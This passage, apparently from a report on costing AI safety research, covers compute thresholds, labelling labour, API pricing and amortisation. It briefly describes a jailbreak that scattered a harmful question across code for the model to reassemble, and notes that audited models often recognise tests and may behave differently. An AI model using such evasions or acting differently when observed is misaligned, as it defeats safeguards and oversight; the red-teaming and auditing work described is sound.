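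Similar reasoning applies to open models, which are free to download but cost money to run. To keep developers from hiding costs in their own free releases, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could make an exception and count anything the same developer released shortly before a project began, for example within six months. A laboratory that trains a model mainly to build a safety tool from it should likewise count that training, even if it gives the model away.

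These choices lead to different entries for the two totals:

| Item | Project cost | Reproduction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and abandoned runs | Include | Leave out |
| Search for good settings | Include | Leave out if the paper gives the chosen settings |
| Generating data, including discarded samples | Include | Leave out if the group released the data |
| Training a teacher for the project | Include | Leave out if the group released the teacher |
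| Running an existing teacher or open model | Include | Include, unless its saved outputs are available |

### What regulators count

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper on cost and compute accounting for policymakers, who need rules that developers can't easily get around. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the costs and computing that a developer spends on the way to the final system, and not only the last training run.
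2. Exclude the cost of producing open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Exclude work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and computing.
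7. Update the thresholds and the rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

Casper and colleagues compared their proposals with the Frontier Model Forum's brief and with an April 2025 draft of the European Commission's guidelines. They report that the draft counted the training of teacher models. The final version, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), came out that July and says that developers need not include it.

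| | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Count | Exclude | Exclude if they contributed only lessons for the researchers |
| Data generated by a model | Count | No specific rule | Count, unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher | Count | No specific rule | Exclude |
| Existing open models | Exclude, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases | No specific rule | Count the training of any weights built into the new model |
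| Repeating calculations to save memory | Count | Exclude | Exclude |
| Tolerance for error | Reasonable estimates | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% |

The Commission's column describes its rules for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the weights. The guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

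The final text therefore leaves open what Casper and colleagues call the distillation loophole. A developer could use a lot of compute to train a teacher model, use much less to train a student on its outputs, and stay below the threshold. The developer would have to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs if those outputs weren't public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues had recommended a broader count that includes any compute that changes the final model's weights or produces training material specific to that model. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total.

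Excluding failed experiments makes sense for the AI Act, which uses compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, because a failed experiment may use a lot of compute without making the model any more capable. But a reviewer who wants to know how much searching went into a result needs to know the compute used by failed experiments, which the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out. For research papers, the first principle of Casper and colleagues is a much better guide.

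### Why a paper can't exempt safety work

Casper and colleagues' third principle, however, would exempt activities such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for risks to national security. They rightly argue that if safety work counted towards a threshold, a developer close to the limit could avoid regulation by doing less of it.

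The European Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) from the total because they don't improve the model's abilities. But it says developers should include any compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's weights, which would include training a model to refuse requests. The Frontier Model Forum treats a safety filter as a separate model, so the filter's compute doesn't count towards the total for the chat model it protects.

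In a paper about a safety method, the exemption would remove the compute that readers want to know about. All the work on the invented group's probe is meant to reduce risk, so its total under the third principle would be zero. The exemption would also hide much of the alignment tax and make methods impossible to compare, since a filter that took 20 GPU-hours to train would have the same reported total as one that took 20,000.

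Deciding which work qualifies would also be hard. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that safety and capability often overlap, and that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work. They would require a justification that auditors can check. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. A paper that reports the full cost of such training doesn't have to decide how much of it was for safety.

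Under the fifth principle from Casper and colleagues, one set of records can serve both purposes. If a developer lists each activity separately, with its hours and cost, a regulator can subtract the safety work and readers of a paper can look up what it cost. Casper and colleagues suggest that each entry describe the activity, explain any estimates and show the calculation. This format would suit an appendix to a research paper equally well.

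### What DeepSeek's $6 million covers

DeepSeek-V3 shows how a narrow count can mislead people even when its authors explain it. The model's widely quoted cost of about $6 million comes from a table in DeepSeek's technical report:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of input the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
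| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported GPU-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's design that training would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is within about 10% of the reported figure. But its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, lower than the reported cost by almost a factor of two, because it implies a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

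The $5.576 million is also an estimate. DeepSeek trained the model on what it calls "our cluster" of 2,048 H800s and multiplied the GPU hours by an assumed rental price. This is a reasonable way to value the computing, but it doesn't show what the company paid for hardware or staff.

DeepSeek discloses part of what it left out, writing that the costs "include only the official training" and exclude earlier research and ablation experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". Readers would need those excluded costs to judge how much it takes to develop such a model from scratch. The report gives no figure for them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they were smaller than the cost of the final run or many times larger.

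DeepSeek explains elsewhere in the report that it distilled reasoning abilities into V3 from a model in its R1 series, but the sentence about exclusions doesn't mention this teacher model. Casper and colleagues are right that the $6 million leaves out the compute spent on training R1, though readers have to infer this from the words "official training". DeepSeek's table lists just $10,000 for all of post-training, the stage that included the distillation.

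How much the teacher would add is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related model, took about a fifth as much computing as pretraining its base model. A fifth of V3's pretraining would be about 533,000 H800-hours, or $1.07 million at DeepSeek's price. If the teacher needed a similar amount and started from a base model that DeepSeek had already paid for, including the teacher would raise the total by about 19%. If the teacher had a separate base model, the increase could be much larger.

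DeepSeek put its warning in the introduction, next to the dollar figure. The abstract, which far more people read, gives only the 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours the model needed "for its full training". A safety paper that gives a cost in its abstract can avoid this problem by briefly stating what the cost covers, as in "$50 for the final training run, excluding labelling and earlier experiments".

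## Counting human labour: annotators, experts and the authors themselves

The hypothetical group's $50 probe depends on $5,000 of human labelling, which is harder to count than computing. A cluster logs processor hours automatically, but someone has to record the hours spent labelling.

### From items to hours to dollars

The basic calculation needs four numbers:

hours = items × people per item × minutes per item ÷ 60

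pay = hours × hourly wage

Suppose another group gives each of 10,000 requests to three annotators, so that a majority vote can settle disagreements, and each annotator spends two minutes on a request. The work takes 10,000 × 3 × 2 ÷ 60 = 1,000 hours. At $20 an hour, it costs $20,000 before overheads.

Overheads can double the bill, as in this invented budget:

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
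| Labels the group keeps | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| Training 20 annotators for three hours each | 60 | $1,200 |
| Replacing the 10% of labels that fail quality checks | 100 | $2,000 |
| Platform fee, at 30% of annotators' pay | – | $6,960 |
| Expert at $50 an hour, spending six minutes on each of 2,000 disagreements | 200 | $10,000 |
| Total | 1,360 | $40,160 |

Real projects have similar costs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, paid applicants for a trial round of labelling even if they failed it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six crowdworkers £234 to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, and the recruitment platform charged another £77.92, equal to a third of their pay. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on AI safety in African languages, had 30 annotators and 15 other staff,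 most of them coordinators who recruited annotators and checked their work.

Labels that a group pays for and then discards can matter even more. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) hired 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant one person or several, and kept the work of only 18. This raised the cost from $40.98 to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Hartmann concludes that local students were cheaper, at $68.75, but that figure covers all seven students, while the crowdworkers' figure counts only those who passed a quality filter. The filter removed the less accurate half of those who had done acceptably on a set of harder items. It kept only two of the students, which would have raised the cost of their labels to about $241 per 100. A paper should therefore report how many labels it discarded and by what rule, and apply that rule to every group it compares.

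A full account of labelling would include:

- the number of items and how many people labelled each one
- the minutes each item took, preferably measured
- the hourly pay, or the price per item
- how the group recruited and trained annotators, and whether it paid them for training
- how many disagreements there were and who resolved them
- platform or agency fees
- labels the group paid for and didn't use

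A paper can report much of its human labour in a few sentences. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people label narratives in documents, reports that each of four students labelled 488 documents at an expected four minutes each and 104 at ten minutes each. Each student received €912.60 for these roughly 50 hours of work, or about €18.30 an hour. Readers can calculate from this that the four students cost about €3,650 in total.

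Few papers report this much detail. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. The papers gave the number of items for 86.0% of the tasks, but described any training for only 18.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend a list much like the one above, including pay and quality control but not time. A paper could therefore follow their whole list and still leave readers unable to calculate what the labels cost.

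### Why hours and wages should be separate

Wages vary so much that a total in dollars is a poor measure of how much work a method needs. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal chatbots in China, paid 16 undergraduates $7 an hour for five hours each, or $560 for 80 hours. *MedFabric* (2026), which tests whether models can detect fabricated medical claims, paid annotators in the United States $50 an hour. At that rate, 80 hours would have cost $4,000.

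Some of this difference reflects skill, since the annotators for *MedFabric* had biomedical training. But location also matters. *LexPilot* paid its two legal experts, who had master's degrees in law, $15 an hour, while *SEA-SafeguardBench* paid students $18. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, paid undergraduates $5 an hour, which was above the local minimum wage wherever it recruited. The 1,000 hours in the example above could cost $5,000 or $50,000. A group that wants to repeat the work needs to know the hours so that it can apply its own wages.

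Labour hours, unlike GPU-hours, can't be converted to FLOP. A paper can add labour and computing costs in dollars, as long as it also lists the labour hours and GPU-hours separately.

Groups that pay by the item should report how long each item takes. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in models' reasoning, paid crowdworkers $0.15 per example. A pilot suggested that each example took about a minute, which gives a wage of about $9 an hour. If each example actually took two minutes, the researchers would pay the same total for twice as many hours of work, and the wage would be half as much.

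Hourly pay is similarly uncertain when a group sets the paid time in advance. Hakimi and colleagues paid each annotator for three hours in their main round, regardless of how fast they worked. The six annotators produced 6,650 labels in that round, so the paid time allows less than ten seconds per comment, with up to two questions to answer about each. That may have been enough, since the comments were short. If it wasn't, the annotators worked more hours than they were paid for and earned less than £9 an hour.

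### Authors, volunteers and red-teamers

Authors often label data themselves and treat the work as free. In their audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues use "Free" as the category for labelling by authors and volunteers. The category is accurate about payments, but another group would still have to find the time or hire someone to do the same work.

Reported costs can hide a lot of human labour when labelling is done in-house. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for unsafe answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. They did the labelling in-house and name GPU time, at 232 to 240 hours, as their main expense.

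The human labour was probably worth more than the computing. People labelled 2,500 pairs of prompts and responses to train the model that scores safety. Experts then reviewed another 2,000 responses, and people compared the method with three rivals on 1,172 prompts each. If one person made each of these roughly 8,000 judgments in two minutes, the work would take 267 hours and cost about $5,300 at $20 an hour. The computing would cost $1,200, even at a generous $5 per GPU-hour. The two minutes are a guess, but labour would remain the larger cost unless each judgment took less than about 30 seconds.

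Authors can price their own time at their salaries or at the wage of someone who could replace them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used standard German academic pay rates to value the labelling of 41 papers at €6,300, but they did not report the total hours. Their description could mean that postdocs, doctoral students and master's students worked 50 hours per group, or that each of these ten people worked 50 hours. With the professors' ten hours included, the first reading gives 160 hours at about €39 each, and the second gives 510 hours at about €12, which is too low for academic staff.

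Some contributors receive something other than money. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labelling opinions in text, students received course credits. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, let people who supplied exam questions choose between payment and co-authorship. Under its payment scheme, someone who supplied 400 questions from one subject and chose co-authorship gave up at least $210. A paper can list such work at the rate it offered to others and note that these contributors received no money.

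The work of expert red-teamers is harder to price. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the low-cost filters that guard Anthropic's Claude models. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Their work would be worth about $87,000 at $50 an hour, or about $260,000 at $150 an hour.

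Anthropic's actual payments may have been much lower. It offered bounties of up to $35,000, depending on how many of the questions an attack got the model to answer. People can spend hundreds of hours on a bounty scheme, find nothing and earn nothing, so the total paid can greatly understate the labour. The total is also a poor guide to what another group should budget, since the number of successful attacks depends on how good the defence is. Authors who use bounties should report both the hours and the total paid.

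The figure of 1,736 hours is incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from API logs, which probably miss the time people spent planning attacks before sending anything. It also covers only the final system. Red-teamers sent about 1.5 million queries to the three other systems in the paper, more than seven times as many as to the final one, so the whole project probably took several times as many hours. Government institutes in the UK and US and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, which adds expert work that other developers may not get.

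### Replacing human labels with model labels

Many groups now have a language model do some or all of the labelling, and pay for API use or computing instead of wages. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a method for making robots safer, used a local model to label its data, which took 8 GPU-hours per environment. Training took between 4 and 700 GPU-hours.

Model labels are usually much cheaper than human ones, but the saving varies widely. The table below gives four comparisons from 2026, including one from *DOCHRL* (Yousif, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for sorting scanned documents. Pounds are converted at $1.334, the rate Hakimi and colleagues used.

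| Study and item | Human cost per item | Model cost per item | Human cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, one text | $0.55 for three crowdworkers, with fees | $0.0025 self-hosted; $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro | 220; 1.5 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, one comment | $0.083 | $0.0011 with GPT-5.2 | 77 |
| Yousif and colleagues, one document | $2.25 | $0.0017 with Gemini 2.5 Flash; $0.004 with GPT-4o mini | 1,300; 560 |
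| Kunilovskaya and colleagues, one paper | €154 | €5.18 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 |

The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice between people and models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, a 14,000-fold range. A claim that model labels are cheaper therefore needs to specify the model. Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT labels cost about a thirtieth as much as crowdworker labels, but models and their prices have changed since, so older ratios like this are mostly of historical interest.

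Estimates of human labour costs also need checking. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of labelling about 42,000 lines at A$87,500 for people and under A$75 for a model. At the stated 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour, one person could label every line for A$8,750. Three people per song, the number the paper specifies, would cost A$26,250. The published figure is higher apparently because the calculation had all ten annotators label the whole dataset. With three people per song, the model is still cheaper, but by a factor of at least 350 rather than nearly 1,200.

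Comparisons of human and model labelling costs tend to leave out the human labels needed to check the model. Hakimi and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of the $316 they give for 3,800 human-labelled ones. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the larger set of model labels. But the $316 is the 3,800 comments' share of the study's $416 labour cost, divided evenly over 5,000 comments. The other 1,200 comments, used to evaluate the classifiers, had three or six annotators each and took more than half of the human labels.

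If every label costs the same, the training labels cost about $194 and the evaluation labels about $222. A group that used GPT-5.2 for the training labels would still need the evaluation labels, so its total would fall from $416 to about $250, a saving of 40% rather than 90%. The percentage saving would be larger for a bigger training set, because the evaluation set needn't grow with it.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues divided their spending similarly between people and models. They spent €6,300 on human labelling to check the model, which then processed the other papers for €8,300, so people accounted for 43% of the combined cost. Safety datasets need human checking too. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, used models to generate its data and then paid 32 native speakers $18 an hour to review samples.

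Showing people the model's label and asking them to correct it may not make checking cheaper. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that this made annotators more confident but no faster, and that they tended to defer to the model. To test the model's accuracy, people should label the items without seeing its answers, and the cost statement should include their full time.

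Human annotators can also help find mistakes in the instructions. In Hartmann's study, the best model was 94.5% accurate, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators. But the instructions classed "everyone" as plural, which contradicted their own definitions, and Hartmann noticed this because annotators kept disagreeing with the instructions. The model mostly followed them as written. For a safety filter, an unclear definition of "harmful" could do more damage than a few wrong labels, so it is worth paying people to label at least a pilot sample.

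### When a group has to pay for labels again

Labelling is a one-time cost if the labels go into a dataset that the group can reuse or release. Pandit and colleagues released their 2,500 labelled pairs, so another group can train on them without paying for labelling. The labels also remain valid for a new checkpoint, because changing the model doesn't change whether a request is harmful.

A change in policy does affect the labels. Suppose the invented group decides to allow requests about testing the security of one's own network, and 1,500 of its 10,000 requests need a second look. At a minute each and $30 an hour, the review takes 25 hours and costs $750. The group can reduce such costs by recording the reasons for each label. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it was hostile. A group that changed its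 definition of hostility could keep the answers to the first question.

Developers need new examples as well as new labels to cover new kinds of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past an earlier version of their filters by scattering a harmful question across computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. A dataset of ordinary harmful requests wouldn't contain such attacks. The researchers conclude that regular human red-teaming remains essential, so developers would have to repeat at least part of the 1,736 hours of work. Repeating the full exercise twice a year would take nearly 3,500 hours annually, or about two full-time workers.

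Human review can also add to the cost of each use. Yousif and colleagues estimate it at $2.25 per document, assuming five minutes' work at $27 an hour, which covers wages and the employer's other costs. If a safety filter handled a million requests a day and sent one in a thousand to a reviewer at that price, the reviews would cost $2,250 a day. Within three days, they would have cost more than all the labels for the invented group's final probe.

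## Counting API spending: tokens, prices and dates

API spending should be easier to count than labour, because the provider meters every call. The invented group calculated its $30 cost for checking labels by multiplying the number of tokens it used by a single price. Real bills combine several prices. Those prices change often, so a dollar total soon goes out of date.

### How a bill adds up

Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input). In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

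Output includes reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working out its answer and which users may never see. On OpenAI's community forum, one reply to meharaz733's question *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of a call with 2,500 input tokens, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. At Sol's prices, the reasoning costs 6 cents and everything else less than 1 cent. A researcher who estimated the bill from the visible text would underestimate it by a factor of about eight.

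Caching lowers the price of repeated input. The provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later call begins with the same text. For Sol, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal input price. Anthropic also charges a tenth for cache reads on most of its models, and a fortieth on some of the newest.

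The cost of using one model is therefore:

cost = (fresh input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Quantities are in tokens and prices are per million tokens. A project that uses several models needs a separate calculation for each. The total should also include any charges for tools, such as OpenAI's $10 per 1,000 web searches.

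The price also depends on how a group uses the model. OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch processing, which suits work that can wait, and double for a faster service on Sol. Very long prompts double Sol's input price and raise its output price by 50%.

Groups usually have to pay for failed calls as well as the retries. This can be a large cost with agents. Hugging Face reports that problems with the test environment affected roughly 40% of agent runs on two benchmarks.

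Suppose each of the invented group's 10,000 checks uses 550 input tokens and 50 output tokens. With Sol, the bill would be close to the original $30, but other choices could change it a lot:

| How the group runs the checks | Cost |
|---|---|
| Standard price, no reasoning | $32 |
| Standard price, with 500 reasoning tokens per check | $132 |
| Batch price, with reasoning | $66 |
| Batch price, with reasoning, repeating 5% of the checks | $69 |

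### How caching can cut a bill or inflate it

Caching matters most for agents because they usually resend the whole conversation with every step. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to check 34,285 benchmark tasks for faults such as unclear instructions or wrong reference answers. Safety and alignment benchmarks were the worst, with major faults in 42.2% of their tasks.

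Wang and colleagues estimated that an audit cost about $0.60 on average. They picked ten audits at random from each of six benchmarks, took the token counts from Claude Code's output and applied Anthropic's prices as of May 2026. Benchmark averages ranged from $0.40 to $0.80, mostly because some tasks took the agent more steps.

A typical audit used 100,000 to 600,000 tokens read from the cache, which cost $0.05 to $0.30 at $0.50 per million. At the full input price of $5 per million, they would have cost $0.50 to $3.00, so a group that repeated the audit without caching might pay two to four times as much in total.

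At $0.60 each, all 34,285 audits would cost about $20,600. This estimate is rough because the sample covers only six of the 168 benchmarks. It also excludes the cost of the separate agent that downloaded and organised each benchmark's files.

Caching can also raise costs if a group sets it up badly, as happened to Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, generates a scenario to test how another, the target, behaves. Targets often identify the scenario as a test and may then behave differently. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had the auditor write several drafts of each move, and used copies of the target to criticise the drafts and choose the most realistic.

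The main version of this technique makes 32 calls per turn: 12 for drafts, 8 for critiques, 11 for comparisons between drafts, and 1 for the target's reply. An ordinary audit makes two. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the technique cost $38.10 per audit, compared with $0.93 for an ordinary audit.

About half of the $38.10 came from a mistake in the code. Each comparison consisted of the transcript so far followed by two drafts, and the code marked the whole message for caching. The drafts were different each time, so later comparisons couldn't reuse the stored text, and the group paid the 25% surcharge for nothing. Ahlqvist and colleagues estimate that caching only the transcript would have reduced the cost to $19.20 per audit, still 21 times the cost of an ordinary one.

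The researchers were right to publish both figures. The higher one is the list price of the tokens they used, and the lower one is what another group could expect to pay with better code. The lower figure depends on approximations that could change it by about 25%, so it shouldn't replace the measured cost. The logs for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't show which tokens came from the cache, so the researchers priced all input for those models at the full rate and described the results as upper bounds.

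### Why dollars need tokens, versions and dates

Prices can fall quickly. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, or half that with Anthropic's batch discount. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20.

Providers can also change only one price. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with 75% cheaper cache reads* (van Weelie, 2026) describes one such change, which took effect on 1 September 2026. The lower price would save a lot of money for an agent that mostly rereads its own conversation, but almost none for a filter that reads short, new requests. Readers can work out the effect on a particular method only if the paper describing it lists each kind of token separately.

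Models divide text into tokens differently, so a token count from one model is only approximate for another. Anthropic warns that its models from Opus 4.7 onwards may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Switching a study from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5 would reduce its bill to between 27% and 36% of the original, assuming the new model's answers were about as long.

Papers should also give the exact version of the model, because some names refer to different models over time. For example, OpenAI's "gpt-daybreak-blue-latest" referred to GPT-5.6 Sol in autumn 2026, but OpenAI plans to switch it to newer models as they come out and charge those models' prices. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by naming both the model (claude-opus-4-7) and the version of Claude Code (2.1.96).

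Anthropic has retired Claude Haiku 3.5 except on two cloud platforms, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Once a model is no longer available anywhere, nobody can exactly repeat a study that used it, even if the paper gives the model's precise name. The token counts still help a group estimate the cost of a similar study with another model.

The date of the prices matters even over a few weeks. The prices for Sol in the invented example were promotional, and OpenAI guaranteed them only until 21 November 2026. Anthropic states in its rate card that a promotional price is not a list price, so authors who report "list prices" should check that they didn't use promotional ones.

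The invented group could report all of this in two sentences: "We checked 10,000 labels with GPT-5.6 Sol through the batch service, using 5.5 million input and 5.5 million output tokens. This cost $66 at OpenAI's promotional prices on 1 October 2026."

### Subscriptions, credits and self-hosted models

The amount a group pays can be much lower than the list price. Some researchers use subscriptions, which include a set amount of use for a fixed fee and which OpenAI prices separately from its API. Others receive free credits or computing from a developer. Anthropic provided most of the computing for the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, who still priced their tokens at list rates. If they had reported only what they paid, readers would have had little idea what the work would cost anyone else.

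The list price is harder to work out afterwards without token counts. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, tested how well models translate mathematics into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Safety papers face the same accounting problems, though this isn't safety research. Han and colleagues put their API spending at about $3,970: $62 for models that answered a single prompt, $3,430 for agents and $480 for model judges.

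They had used subscriptions for some of the early agent runs. To make all the runs comparable, they estimated API prices from how long each run took and how fast the provider's models produce tokens. This isn't very reliable, because agents spend some of their time waiting for tools such as the Lean compiler. Each of the four Claude runs comes to about $15 an hour, although two of them used extra search and compilation tools. The two runs with OpenAI's Codex agent come to $71 and $16 an hour, a difference that the method doesn't explain.

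These estimates make up 86% of the $3,970 total, so the true figure could be quite different. Researchers who use a subscription should save the token counts as they go.

Han and colleagues also list the models they ran on their own processors at $0.00. That is correct for API charges, and they state that the total excludes those runs, but the runs weren't free. They ran Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on eight Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro processors, and give no running time for the two agent experiments that used it. If these took as long as the same experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 (about 122 hours), they used about 970 GPU-hours. This would cost roughly $1,460 at an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, more than a third of the reported total. A paper that compares hosted and self-hosted models should give GPU-hours for the self-hosted ones, because listing them at $0.00 will always make them look cheaper.

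### Spending on the method and on its evaluation

Many safety papers use language models both in the method and to evaluate it. Users of the method have to pay only for the first, while a group that repeats the study has to pay for both. Ahlqvist and colleagues report the two separately for each experiment:

| Experiment | Producing the audits | Judging their realism |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison on four target models | $27,100 | $17,900 |
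| Varying the number of drafts and critiques | $14,400 | $9,500 |
| Comparison with longer ordinary audits | $8,300 | $12,700 |
| Another way of choosing between drafts | $33,000 | $15,000 |
| Why audits drifted from their instructions | $8,000 | $3,500 |
| Experiments with coding agents | $10,000 | $33,200 |
| Total | $100,800 | $91,800 |

The last row of experiments mainly concerns a second technique, which runs the target inside a real coding tool. Rescoring the transcripts with other judges cost roughly another $9,000 to $17,000, bringing the total to about $200,000.

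Ahlqvist and colleagues also report that they left out $32,000 spent on pilot runs and earlier versions of the drafting technique, so the project cost at least $230,000 or so. They don't give a figure for developing the coding technique. Their cost tables would be even more useful if they included token totals and the date of the prices.

Nearly half of the money in the table went on judging realism, with the target model comparing each finished audit to transcripts of real use. This step checked whether the technique had worked, so someone who only wanted to audit a model could skip it. In the 11 comparisons per turn, a model also judges which text looks more realistic, but these are part of the technique, so every user has to pay for them.

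An auditor would also need a judge to decide whether the target misbehaved. Ahlqvist and colleagues leave the cost of the judge out of their cost per audit because it is about the same for every technique. In their study it is at most 5% of the cost of producing the audits, but a company budgeting for audits would need to include it.

A model judge can cost more to run than the agent it grades. In PaperBench, where an agent tries to replicate 20 papers, the agent's API use costs about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1. According to Hugging Face, grading costs another $1,320 with the smaller o3-mini as the judge, but would cost about $16,600 with o1. A paper should therefore name the judge and report its cost separately.

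Han and colleagues give a useful breakdown of API costs by model. They compared their automatic metric for scoring translations with a panel of three models. They called each model 9,207 times, which cost $324 for Claude Opus 4.7, $98 for GPT-5.4 and $58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel agreed with human experts on 78.5% of the outputs, compared with 98.8% for the metric. The panel's $480 total is an evaluation cost, because using the metric doesn't require the panel.

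### What repeated runs cost

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run can be misleading. The analysis on Hugging Face by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, cites a customer-service test in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

Repeating an evaluation multiplies its API cost. Testing nine models once on each of nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000. Eight runs of one agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000.

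Running the leaderboard eight times costs eight times as much as running it once, but if the runs are independent, averaging them reduces the random error from run to run only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. By testing only the most informative tasks, researchers have cut the cost of simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models, but the best comparable method for agents cuts costs only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With that method, eight runs of the leaderboard would still cost between about $91,000 and $160,000.

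Groups with little money therefore have to run each test once, use fewer tasks or leave out the most expensive models, which weakens their evidence. The EvalEval analysis warns that if only leading developers can afford reliable results, evaluation will be concentrated in the companies that build the models. Free computing from those companies helps, but it makes outside researchers depend on the firms they are assessing. Ahlqvist and colleagues disclose that they tested Anthropic's models, that Anthropic supplied most of their computing, and that it employs one of them. A group without such support would need about $200,000 to repeat all of these experiments.

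Using the technique on a single model is much cheaper, but repeated runs still raise the cost substantially. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 149 scenarios in their main comparison. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target and the caching mistake fixed, auditing every scenario once would cost about $2,900, and auditing each one eight times would cost about $23,000. Eight rounds of ordinary audits would cost about $1,100. Reporting the cost of one run and the number of runs can help smaller groups plan.

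## Separating one-time from recurring costs

Each audit using the technique from Ahlqvist and colleagues costs roughly the same, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of audits. Trained tools also have a one-time cost. The invented group's probe cost $5,080 to build and costs almost nothing to run, so its cost per request depends mainly on how many requests it screens.

### Total cost, amortised cost and the break-even point

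Let F be the one-time cost of a method, c the recurring cost of one use, and n the number of uses. Then:

total cost = F + nc

amortised cost = F/n + c

The amortised cost spreads the one-time cost evenly over all the uses. It falls as n grows and gets closer and closer to c.

Now suppose method 1 costs more to build than method 2 but less to run. The two totals are equal when F1 + nc1 = F2 + nc2, which gives:

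break-even point = (F1 − F2) ÷ (c2 − c1)

The numerator is the extra cost of building method 1, and the denominator is its saving per use. If the result isn't a whole number, method 1 becomes cheaper at the next whole number of uses. A method that costs more to build and more to run never breaks even.

The invented group could compare its probe with a hosted language model that checks each request and needs no training. At the prices in the previous section, a check with GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.0032 if the model doesn't reason first. If the probe costs nothing to run, the break-even point is $5,080 ÷ $0.0032, or about 1.6 million requests. A service that receives a million requests a day would reach that number on the second day. One that receives 1,000 a day would need more than four years, and the chat model would almost certainly change before then, which would add refresh costs. If the provider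 halved the hosted model's price, the break-even point would double.

The formula assumes that the two methods are equally good. If the probe misses twice as many harmful requests as the language model, the break-even point is only the point at which the worse method becomes cheaper.

### A worked example: repairing safety after fine-tuning

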